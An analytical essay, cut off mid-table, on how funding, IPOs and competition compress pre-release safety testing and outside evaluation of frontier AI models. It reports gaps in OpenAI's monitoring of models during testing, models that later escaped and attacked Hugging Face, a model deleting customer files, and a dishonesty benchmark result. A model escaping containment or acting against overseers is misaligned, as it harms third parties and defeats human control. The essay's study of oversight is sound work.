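Delaying a release for more testing can threaten the survival of a young company with little money. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, explains why such a company may take too little care. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and argues for a larger role for insurers, but this explanation comes from earlier work in economics.

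A company cannot lose more than it has. If an accident does ten times as much damage as the company can pay for, other people bear nine-tenths of the cost, and the company has little financial reason to prevent that share of the damage. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof".

Evans and Gilpatric, two economists whose model Trout describes, add that a company that goes bankrupt also loses its future profits. How much care it takes therefore depends on what it thinks is most likely to bankrupt it. A company that mainly fears the cost of an accident may take even more care than is efficient. If it mainly fears running out of money because profits are poor, it takes less care than it would if it were merely judgment-proof (unable to pay the full damages it might owe), because every dollar spent on safety brings bankruptcy closer.

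Suppose, using invented numbers, that a full test cuts the chance of a ruinous accident from 1% to 0.1%, but the delay raises a start-up's chance of running out of money from 30% to 35%. The start-up survives 64.9% of the time with the full test and 69.3% without it. For a rich competitor, the same delay raises the chance of running out of money only from 1% to 1.5%, so it survives 98.4% of the time with the full test and 98.0% without it. If each company considers only its own survival and ignores harm to others, the start-up should skip the full test and the rich competitor should run it.

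The model was designed for accidents that hurt outsiders, such as pollution, where safety is only a cost to the company. Trout points out that making a product safer can also make it better and more profitable, up to a point. The argument therefore applies better to an AI model that helps a stranger build a weapon than to one that gives a paying customer wrong answers. Empirical studies find that companies with low operating margins have less safe products or more workplace injuries, but tight budgets could explain that even if the companies made no calculation about survival.

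Venture capitalists have less to fear from one company's failure than its founders do. They hold shares in many companies, can lose only what they put into each, and make most of their money from the few that grow enormously. That gives them a reason to prefer a risky, fast strategy to a safe, slow one.

*The Interaction between Product Market and Financing Strategy* (Hellmann and Puri, 2000) found that high-technology start-ups in Silicon Valley with venture capital brought a product to market significantly sooner than those without it, especially if they were innovators rather than imitators. This may be partly because venture capitalists choose companies that would have been quick anyway. Money and advice can also speed up a company without making it less careful, for example by letting it hire more engineers. The study measured time to market, not time spent on testing, and it predates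 today's AI developers by two decades.

Unlike the start-up in the example, Anthropic is not close to failing. Of its $104 billion net loss for the first nine months of 2026, $94.3 billion came from increases in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments, which rose because the company itself became more valuable. It had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still held most of it. With that money and the roughly $79.4 billion it expected from the offering, it could pay its next twelve months of computing commitments three times over.

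The survival argument probably applies better to smaller developers, but it could apply to Anthropic if its revenue stopped growing while the payments due by 2030 continued. Even a rich developer can be unable to pay the damages from a large enough disaster. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic tells investors that insurers, perhaps even the whole industry together, may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

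### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks. One is that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", now that Anthropic's models contribute to its own research, according to an Associated Press report carried by KSAT. The company also warns there that it may be unable to train competitive models if it fails to secure enough computing power or to use it well. Investors thus read that the company might lose customers by moving too slowly, as well as that it might move too fast to test its models properly.

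A warning in a prospectus is weak evidence about what a company does. Companies list almost everything that could go wrong, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic's warning shows that its managers and lawyers think testing could fall behind development, but it does not show that testers have lost any time.

David Hsu, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic wanted investors to pay for a race towards AI that acts more independently, even though it admitted that safety might not keep up. The blogger thezvi thinks the company plays down the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. On his reading, Anthropic will, on its own initiative, give independent evaluators a place inside the company, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too.

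*How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, a Wall Street Journal article from September 2026 republished by Hindustan Times, describes Anthropic and OpenAI competing with each other and with Chinese developers while preparing stock offerings that could value each company in the trillions. Three days after Anthropic filed confidentially to go public in June, it announced that it was on a path towards AI that improves itself, and its officials said the world needed a way to slow or pause development. OpenAI published a similar warning less than a week later, on the day it said it had also filed. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, notes that both companies also released their most powerful models within the same fortnight.

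That timing could mean that the offerings hurried the releases. But work on both was moving so fast in 2026 that they were bound to overlap, even if the companies planned them separately.

There is very little direct evidence of investors asking for shorter tests. The contracts, the share price and the press accounts show why a developer might want to release early, but none of them records such a request. Requests like this would normally stay private, so the lack of a record doesn't show that none were made. Investors may also not need to ask, because managers know what the company owes and what investors expect, and can shorten a schedule on their own.

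### What gives a developer room to wait

OpenAI has shown that a developer can put off a public offering. Sam Altman said in September 2026 that the company would not go public that year, because an offering would be inappropriate while concern about the safety of advanced AI was growing, StartupCafe reports. The delay removed a deadline, at least for some months. OpenAI may not have given up much by waiting, though, since its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told staff a month earlier that it might list in 2027, or sooner if the business kept growing strongly. Some sceptics quoted in the Wall Street Journal's account thought both companies also had financial reasons to wait.

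Altman's decision probably also eased the pressure on Anthropic to list early. When Anthropic filed its draft in June, analysts argued that being first could be decisive because investors might not want two large AI offerings at once, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. With OpenAI out for the year, Anthropic had less to lose from listing late, but it still went ahead in November.

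Once a company has the money, it can use some of it to give itself more time. On the day of the listing, Amodei said the offering had strengthened Anthropic's finances and promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, in a message quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He may well mean it, and the cash makes the promise more believable than it would be from a start-up with six months of money left. But on the first day of trading, Anthropic had not yet had to give anything up to keep it. The promise will be tested when Anthropic has to decide whether to postpone a release while a competitor goes ahead.

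Shareholders would find it hard to punish Anthropic's managers for delaying a model's release. The seven founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, and four of them can decide how to cast those votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly.

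These arrangements protect managers who choose to be cautious, but they do not ensure caution. The founders also own ordinary shares, and each planned to sell about $250 million worth in the offering, although they have made non-binding pledges to eventually give away 80% of their shares. According to thezvi, the founders can overrule the trust if employees support them, and the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Investors who cannot outvote the founders can still sell their shares, which can lower the price and make it harder to raise more money and to keep staff who are paid partly in shares.

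Disclosure rules create some opposing pressure, because SEC staff can ask a company to explain its risks and contracts more fully before it sells shares. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) found that Anthropic left the table of contractual obligations blank in its first confidential draft, five confidential amendments and the October public filing, and filled it in only in November. The SEC staff's review may have prompted that change, although companies also revise their filings for other reasons.

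A prospectus mostly covers risks to investors' own money. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic's filing says little about the risks to everyone else and proposes a second prospectus for the public. A company can warn that testing might fall behind without saying how many days its testers had for any particular model, which an outsider would need to know to judge the warning.

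Investors also have their own reasons to want careful testing. Some hold shares in several AI companies, and Anthropic warns that a serious incident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry. In the earlier example of two firms that each gain by hurrying, someone who owned both would want them to test fully, because the owner would have 100 if both did so and 84 if both hurried. Alphabet is roughly in this position, since it owns Google DeepMind and has a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion. However, owning a stake in a competitor doesn't necessarily give Alphabet control over its release dates, and Alphabet would presumably still like its own models to win.

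The size of the possible loss matters even more. Suppose an incident would wipe out half of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion value. A four-week test that costs $420 million would then pay for itself if it lowered the chance of that incident by about 0.06 percentage points. Even if the delay cost $11 billion, the test would only have to lower the chance by about 1.5 percentage points. If the failure would cost the company just $1 billion, the $420 million test would have to lower its chance by 42 percentage points. Shareholders who think only of their own money therefore have a strong reason to pay for tests that might prevent a catastrophe, if they believe one is possible, and much less reason to pay for tests that catch ordinary failures.

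## How release dates cut into testing inside the developers

Managers can shorten testing without ordering it, by keeping the release date fixed when earlier work runs late. Many tests have to wait until a model is nearly finished, so they fall in the last weeks before release, and the delay leaves testers less time to run them.

### When training runs late

Suppose a developer sets aside 12 weeks for the last stage of training, 4 weeks for testing, and 1 week for writing up the results and deciding whether to release the model. If training takes 15 weeks and the release date does not move, only 2 weeks remain. The write-up and decision still take 1 week, so testers get 1 week instead of 4. A 25% overrun in training therefore cuts testing time by 75%. Testers lose the same 3 weeks if training finishes on time but the developer brings the release forward by 3 weeks to answer a rival.

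A short schedule also leaves little time to act on a bad result. If testers have four weeks and find a weak safeguard in the second, engineers have about two weeks to repair and retest it. With only one week of testing, almost any serious finding will delay the release. Knowing this, everyone involved may be slower to call an ambiguous result serious.

A developer can always postpone a release, but this gets harder as the date approaches. By then, customers may be expecting the model and a rival may be about to release its own.

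### Ways to save time

A developer that keeps its release date can fit the assessment into the time left in several ways, each with a drawback. The last column gives a judgement about when that drawback is smallest.

| Way to save time | What it costs | When it does least harm |
|---|---|---|
| Run fewer tests | Evidence on the risks or methods left out | The missing tests have rarely changed a decision |
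| Test an earlier checkpoint | Assurance that the results hold for the final model | Little training remains and the scores are far below the threshold |
| Rely on a previous model's results | Direct evidence about the new model | The new model is weaker than the old one |
| Keep testing after launch | The chance to fix a problem before people meet it | The developer withholds the untested features |
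| Publish the system card late | Outside scrutiny at launch | The card follows within days |

A developer that tested a checkpoint can repeat some of the tests on the final model. Suppose the checkpoint completed 30% of 1,000 dangerous tasks, and the developer reruns a random 100 of them. The new score will usually be within about 9 percentage points of the final model's true rate, so the developer would notice a jump to 60% but could easily miss a rise to 35%. Missing that rise matters a lot if the model needs stronger protection at 33%, but hardly at all if the threshold is 80%.

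Using a stronger model's test results to judge a weaker model is safer than the reverse. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025, saying it was "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks, Fortune (2025) reports. If a stronger model cannot help someone build a weapon, a weaker one probably cannot either, but a weak model's failure is little evidence that a more capable successor would also fail. Even a stronger model's results only support conclusions about the weaker model's abilities, since the weaker model can still have worse safeguards.

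A developer that publishes a system card late may still have had every test result on the day of release. But nobody outside the developer can check that, and criticism of the tests comes too late to affect the launch.

### OpenAI, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2

OpenAI tested GPT-4, the usual point of comparison, for about six months before releasing it in 2023. The six-month figure comes from an April 2025 Financial Times report on the testing of a later model, o3. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises the report.

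The best-documented case of short testing is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply its new safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that testers had compressed the framework's evaluations into one week. Three people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that members of the safety team felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. According to the article, the company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began.

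A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, confirmed that the evaluations took one week. He said a week was enough to complete them but acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed". Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but said the launch had been stressful. She added that OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future.

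The week of testing followed several weeks of preparation. The team held dry runs and booked human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have little time to analyse the results, so the schedule shortened the review as well as the tests.

In April, the representative had agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a sensible way to deal with a bad result, and it let OpenAI keep the launch date whatever the tests found. But it did not protect against problems that a one-week test missed.

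The length of the test is close to an established fact, because a company representative confirmed it. Unnamed people alleged the pressure, although William Saunders, a former research engineer, made a similar allegation openly. He described "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. Nobody quoted in the article claimed that the test had missed a dangerous ability, and the employees who complained had expected the model to pass. Outsiders waited about three months for details, until OpenAI published its *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August.

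The Financial Times report on o3 came nearly a year after the GPT-4o launch. It cited eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They said staff and outside groups now had only days to evaluate models, and the tests had become less thorough. They said the pressure came from competitors such as Meta, Google and xAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one current tester who called the change "reckless".

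The report also described two of the shortcuts in the table. OpenAI had promised to test for misuse by giving models extra training to reveal how much they could help someone make, for example, a biological weapon. It had run such tests only on older, less capable models. The Decoder points out that OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini gave such a result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. The company also tested checkpoints rather than final versions, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

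OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. It also said that no standard required the extra training and that it documented its methods openly. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. In these replies, OpenAI did not dispute that the tests were shorter.

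Comparing six months with a few days probably exaggerates how much testing time fell. The six months seem to cover all testing of GPT-4, while the few days are the time particular testers had with a new model. OpenAI could also reuse tests that it had to invent for GPT-4. But automation doesn't explain why OpenAI left newer models out of the special misuse tests, an omission outsiders can check in the company's own report.

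Four days after the Financial Times article, OpenAI published a new version of its framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a growing set of automated evaluations that can "keep up with this faster cadence" of releases, while experts continue to do slower "deep dives". OpenAI thus took the pace of releases as given and adapted its tests to it.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December 2025 but brought the target forward to 9 December after Google released Gemini 3, according to a report by The Verge relayed in iClarified's *OpenAI Accelerates GPT-5.2 Launch to Next Week Amid 'Code Red'* (2025). OpenAI released the model on 11 December, so the change brought the release forward by at most 20 days. Some employees apparently wanted more time to develop the model, according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* (2025).

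OpenAI disputed this explanation. Altman had declared a "code red" after the Gemini release and moved staff and computing power to ChatGPT. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, said the code red had helped but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". Kahn (2025) reports in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that selected customers had been trying the model for several weeks, which would mean OpenAI finished it before the code red. The safety tests may also have been finished by then. Competition may well have moved the release date, but none of these accounts shows that OpenAI cut a safety test to meet it.

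### The employees' warnings of 2026

The most direct account of a release date overriding a safety concern is a September 2026 New York Times report, carried by DT Next. Two OpenAI employees told top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed. Models in testing later broke out and attacked the company Hugging Face.

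The Times, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, saw messages from the employees. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company took every report of a security problem seriously and had internal channels for such reports. He also said it recognised "a need to move faster" to improve its security.

This complaint concerned how closely OpenAI watched its models during tests, not how long the tests lasted. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. It also acknowledges that earlier monitoring did not cover every run in which a model used tools. This supports the employees' complaint about gaps, but not their account of the executives' motive.

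Two further allegations are weaker evidence. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and spread the work across other teams before a public offering. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court has yet to rule on that allegation.

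### Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic

Reports about OpenAI's rivals mostly concern missing documents and changed promises, because few people have spoken about how long those companies test their models. It is therefore impossible to say whether OpenAI tests for less time than its rivals or has just had more employees who were willing to talk.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report (Fortune, 2025). The campaign group PauseAI has compiled a timeline of what followed. On 16 April, Google published a model card for the "Preview" version, which was essentially the same as the "Experimental" version already in use. The card did not mention external testing until 28 April, when Google added a reference to outside testers without naming them. A longer report seems to have followed in late June.

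Google called it "inaccurate" to suggest that it had broken its commitments, according to Fortune. A Google DeepMind spokesperson later told TIME that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside groups had tested Gemini 2.5. If so, the first model card left out tests that had taken place. The episode shows that Google released the model before its documentation, and perhaps nothing more. Google also labeled the first version experimental, which let people use the model before the company published the report it considered due.

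Fortune reported that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's first one and also drew criticism from safety researchers. Neither card is detailed enough to show how long the company tested its model.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no system card at all, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, describes. A researcher at a rival company claimed that xAI, unlike Google and OpenAI, did nothing to assess safety before release. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, called it "false" that the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities, according to Futurism. Without a published card, outsiders could not settle the matter.

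xAI soon published a safety framework and its first model card. One of its conditions for release was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model lies under pressure. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that a week later xAI announced the release of Grok Code Fast 1, whose rate was 71.9%. xAI argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 and that people would mainly use it for coding. Those may be good reasons to expect less harm, but xAI released the model knowing that it was above the limit, so more testing time would not have changed the decision. By April 2026, xAI was publishing more, and its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation.

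In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth AI Safety Level, ASL-4, by the time it had a model at ASL-3. These levels set out how much protection a model needs. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that the company's policy at the time gave capability thresholds for ASL-4 but lacked another part of the promised definition, the detailed "warning sign evaluations" that would show a model approaching those thresholds.

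Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated, that it had changed the system in October 2024, and that it had ruled out Opus 4 needing the higher protections. Obsolete does not claim that Anthropic shortened any test of the model. There is also evidence of restraint at Anthropic, which said in late 2026 that it had decided to delay the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

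### When a rival's release changes the standard

A developer under pressure can also keep the test but lower the standard the model has to meet. This may save more time than shortening the test, because a model that misses the standard can need several rounds of adding safeguards and checking that they work.

Safety frameworks should prevent this by setting the standard before anyone knows the results. Of the twelve frameworks that METR compared in March 2025, eight included conditions for halting a planned release and seven for halting development. But companies write these rules themselves and can revise them.

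In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI says it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

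These conditions stop OpenAI from changing its requirements without saying so or matching the least careful company, but they still tie its minimum standard to that company's behaviour. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 100, OpenAI requires 80, and a rival releases a dangerous model at 40. OpenAI could then lower its requirement to 50 and still be more protective than the rival. If every other developer had the same clause, that one release could bring them all down to just above 40. OpenAI would also judge for itself whether the conditions were met, while it was losing customers to the rival.

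Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. It is now least likely to pause when the race is close, which is also when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. If the median lead of about seven weeks on Epoch AI's index is too short to count as significant, even the leading company would seldom have to pause. There is a case for the change, because if rivals carry on, a pause by one company may do little to reduce the danger and gives up influence to companies that may take less care.

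OpenAI's standards have mostly become stricter since the summer of 2026. On 18 August, the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue training an advanced model by reinforcement learning (rewarding it for good results). By November, a model needed a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI concedes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the new requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

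The clause about rivals still seems to be in OpenAI's written framework after these changes. The company's August post does not mention it, and its *Safety* page lists no revised framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have since proposed common standards so that developers who put safety first do not fall behind, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They said the company's own pause in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage. Common standards would remove much of the reason for the clause, but until they exist, OpenAI can still relax its requirements in response to a careless rival.

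### Whether one more risky model adds risk

These clauses rest on the idea that a model adds little risk if people can already get the same help elsewhere. If one library removed a chemistry textbook that could help a poisoner, no one would be safer if every other library kept a copy. *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends safety frameworks especially for models that create "heightened marginal risk", meaning they do more than replace existing tools. OpenAI likewise tracks only risks that are "net new".

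Each company can be right that releasing its own model adds no risk, even when the companies' releases together increase it. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success with ordinary tools and a 3% chance with either or both of two equally capable models. Once one company has released its model, the other can truthfully say that its own adds nothing. If each expects the other to release, both can make this argument and both will release, together tripling the attacker's chance of success.

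Small increases in risk can also compound. Suppose the rule allows a new model to raise an attacker's chance of success by up to 10% relative to the best model already available. If the new model had used the full allowance at each of the 17 changes of lead that Epoch AI counted, the attacker's chance would have risen about fivefold, even though every release complied with the rule.

Developers can keep rivals' releases from weakening their risk thresholds by measuring risk against a fixed baseline. In the version of its policy that METR compared, Anthropic measured what an attacker could do with the model against what they could do with "2023-level online resources", so a rival's new model does not make Anthropic's own look safer. Meta's first framework set its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, a test that becomes easier to pass each time a rival releases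 a similar model. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* uses whether the model would "substantially contribute" to one, which is stricter because several models can each contribute substantially to the same attack.

If the baseline stays fixed while better models become common, a developer may have to hold back a model that would make no difference to the risk, and lose sales without preventing any harm. It would be reasonable to move the baseline now and then, preferably through a body that has no model waiting for release. It is much harder to defend a developer that moves the baseline itself, in the middle of an assessment, because a rival has just released something.

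A company's new model usually adds some risk even when a rival already offers a similar one. Suppose two models each refuse a dangerous request nine times out of ten, and their weaknesses are unrelated. An attacker who can try both gets through 19% of the time, compared with 10% for an attacker limited to one. The second model also keeps dangerous help available if the first company repairs its safeguards or withdraws its product.

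The argument that a model adds little risk covers only harm that people could do just as well with another company's model. It does not apply when a model deletes a customer's files or escapes from a test, because a rival's product would not have done that damage. A developer can make the argument only if it knows what both models can do, so it has to test its own and find out about the rival's. The argument may justify lighter safeguards after those tests, but it cannot justify skipping them.

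## How much time outside testers get and what they cannot establish

External evaluators have usually had between three working days and three weeks to test a new model before its release. That can be enough time to show that a model has a dangerous capability, but it is seldom enough to rule one out. For some recent models, more time alone would not have been enough to do so.

### Documented access windows

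*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen (June 2026), lists the testing periods for which a developer or evaluator had published an exact or approximate length. Miclchen drafted the list with an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, then spot-checked and corrected it. The entries for o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 match the developers' system cards. The other entries rely on the passages that miclchen quotes.

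The last column below counts the weekdays in each period, which is the most working time an evaluator could have had without working weekends.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Documented time | Weekdays, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | Access from 28 August to 9 September | 9 |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | Access from 3 to 9 September | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work took one week | About 5 |
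| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days with an earlier checkpoint | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | 15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | First checkpoint four weeks before release; three weeks of evaluation | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access one week before release | 5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks of evaluation | 10 |
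| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days of testing | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | One week, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days of testing | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | First checkpoint 12 days before release; length of access not stated | 8 |
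| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Assessment from 2 to 9 April | 6 |

Thirteen of the fourteen entries show access periods shorter than the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice suggests. METR could have had 20 with GPT-5, but only if its access lasted until the day before release, and it delivered preliminary results six days before the launch. The list ends in April 2026, so it doesn't show whether access periods have changed since then. METR's account of its later work on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol describes the kinds of access it had but not how long that access lasted.

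Some entries give how long an evaluator had access to the model, and others give how long the evaluator spent working. The two figures for o3 may be the same, since 15 working days make three weeks.

Testing time shows no clear trend either. METR had about a week with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4.5, about three weeks with o3 and GPT-5, and then two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models stayed at about a week in late 2025 and then dropped to three working days. METR's three weeks with o3 are hard to reconcile with the Financial Times report of April 2025 that outside groups had only days with OpenAI's new models, though other groups may have had less time than METR.

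Earlier models seem to have had much longer outside testing. OpenAI began recruiting experts to probe GPT-4 about seven months before its launch, and red-teamers worked on versions of GPT-4o for roughly two and a half months before its release. The comparison is loose, though, because these periods cover whole programmes with many participants. miclchen points out that the documents do not include how long any one tester had access.

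Many developers publish no length at all, and those that do may not be typical. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign and research group that rates developers' safety practices, gathered some of the missing figures in 2025 from company documents and a survey. It recorded the longest continuous access that each company gave any external evaluator before release:

| Developer and model | Longest continuous access | Evaluators |
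|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | More than 2 weeks, up to 3 | Named |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | More than 3 weeks, up to 5 | Not named |
| xAI, Grok 4 | More than 5 weeks | Not named |

The two companies that reported the longest testing windows did not name their evaluators, so outsiders cannot ask the evaluators to confirm the figures. xAI's figure is its own survey answer. For Google, it is also unclear what counted as "before release". The version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that the institute mentions is labelled "05-06". If that stands for 6 May, the public had already been using an earlier version for more than a month.

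### Days on the calendar and days of work

An evaluator with a week of access usually gets less than a week of useful testing, because someone has to connect the model to the evaluator's software, check that it runs properly, and write up the results in time for the developer to read them. Apollo received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on a Saturday and a second two days later. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that its testing time was shorter than the 12 days before the launch.

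Usage limits can further reduce the time testers have. In *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published by Axios in July 2026, testers said they sometimes had days instead of weeks, and that they often shared one connection to the model with other testers and quickly reached its usage cap. The Future of Life Institute found that Google and xAI capped evaluators' use too, though at higher limits than those for ordinary customers.

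Suppose a test has 200 tasks, the tester runs each one ten times, and each run uses a million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The whole test then needs 2 billion tokens. If the developer allows 400 million a day, the test takes five days, which fills the working week and leaves no time to fix a fault and start again. If four evaluators share that allowance equally, each needs 20 days. In this case, raising the daily allowance would help as much as extending the testing period, without delaying the release.

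A longer window also helps only if the evaluator has staff free to use it. Charnock and colleagues argue that more time gives better results, but they assume that the number of staff stays the same, so that longer access means more hours of expert work. A small organisation that tests models for several developers may not be able to keep the same number of staff on each model when two releases fall in the same month.

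Some of the delay in outside testing comes before testers receive the model. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. At that price, a test with 20 flaws would cost $1–2 million before anyone ran it. Giving testers longer access to the model would not lower that cost.

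### Working on the developer's terms

Most external evaluators test a model by agreement with its developer. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators therefore have to "stay on their good side". He thinks this dependence leads to short testing periods and limited access. An evaluator that publicly refuses an offer of three days of testing may get no access next time, although Chan gave no example of a developer punishing anyone for this.

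Developers also influence what evaluators can publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post about the results. METR says the review did not change any of its conclusions. But it adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so readers should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

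Companies differ in how much control they keep over what is reported from outside testing. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI has the final say on what its system cards include from an external evaluation. At Google DeepMind, external testers chose their own methods for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the company's experts rated how serious the results were and wrote the reports. The Chinese developer Z.ai said evaluators could publish without its approval once a model was released.

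The developer also decides how much evaluators learn about the model. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper from January 2026, reports that evaluators rarely if ever receive training data, basic documentation, or access to the model's internal workings or its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The paper probably overstates the lack of access to the chain of thought, because METR has read the reasoning of GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It may still be right about most evaluators, since OpenAI has cooperated unusually closely with METR.

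### Why a weak attempt understates a model

A short testing window does the most obvious damage to elicitation, or drawing out a model's full ability. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can break into computer systems. The tester first needs a helpful-only version, because a refusal looks like a failure even if the model has the skill. The tester then needs a scaffold, the software that lets the model run commands, see the results and take the next step. After that, the tester runs the tasks and reads the records of the failed attempts.

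Some of those failures are the model's own, such as never finding the weakness in the target. Others come from the set-up, such as when a tool crashes, the model runs out of permitted steps, or it gives the right answer in the wrong format. The tester repairs these faults and runs the tasks again, which often exposes new faults. When repairs stop helping, the tester can give the model more attempts or more computing power, or train it further on similar tasks.

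Suppose the model solves 40 of 100 tasks in the first round, and half of the 60 failures come from faults in the set-up. After repairs, it solves 20 of those 30, which brings its score to 60%. If access ended after the first round, the tester would report 40%. A developer whose policy required stronger safeguards at 50% would then wrongly conclude that it did not need them.

The 40% would still be accurate as a lower bound, because the model did solve those 40 tasks. Even 60% is only a lower bound, since someone with a better scaffold or more patience might get the model to solve more tasks. An evaluator can raise the lower bound quickly, but setting an upper bound takes much longer because the evaluator has to become confident that no reasonable further effort would help.

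METR said it could not confidently put an upper bound on the abilities of o1-preview and o1-mini. In its tests, neither model did better than the best public model METR had previously evaluated. But a small amount of work on the scaffold had improved performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

The size of the effect is hard to predict. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 contains several comparisons in which the model stayed the same and only the set-up changed:

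| Test | Change in set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|
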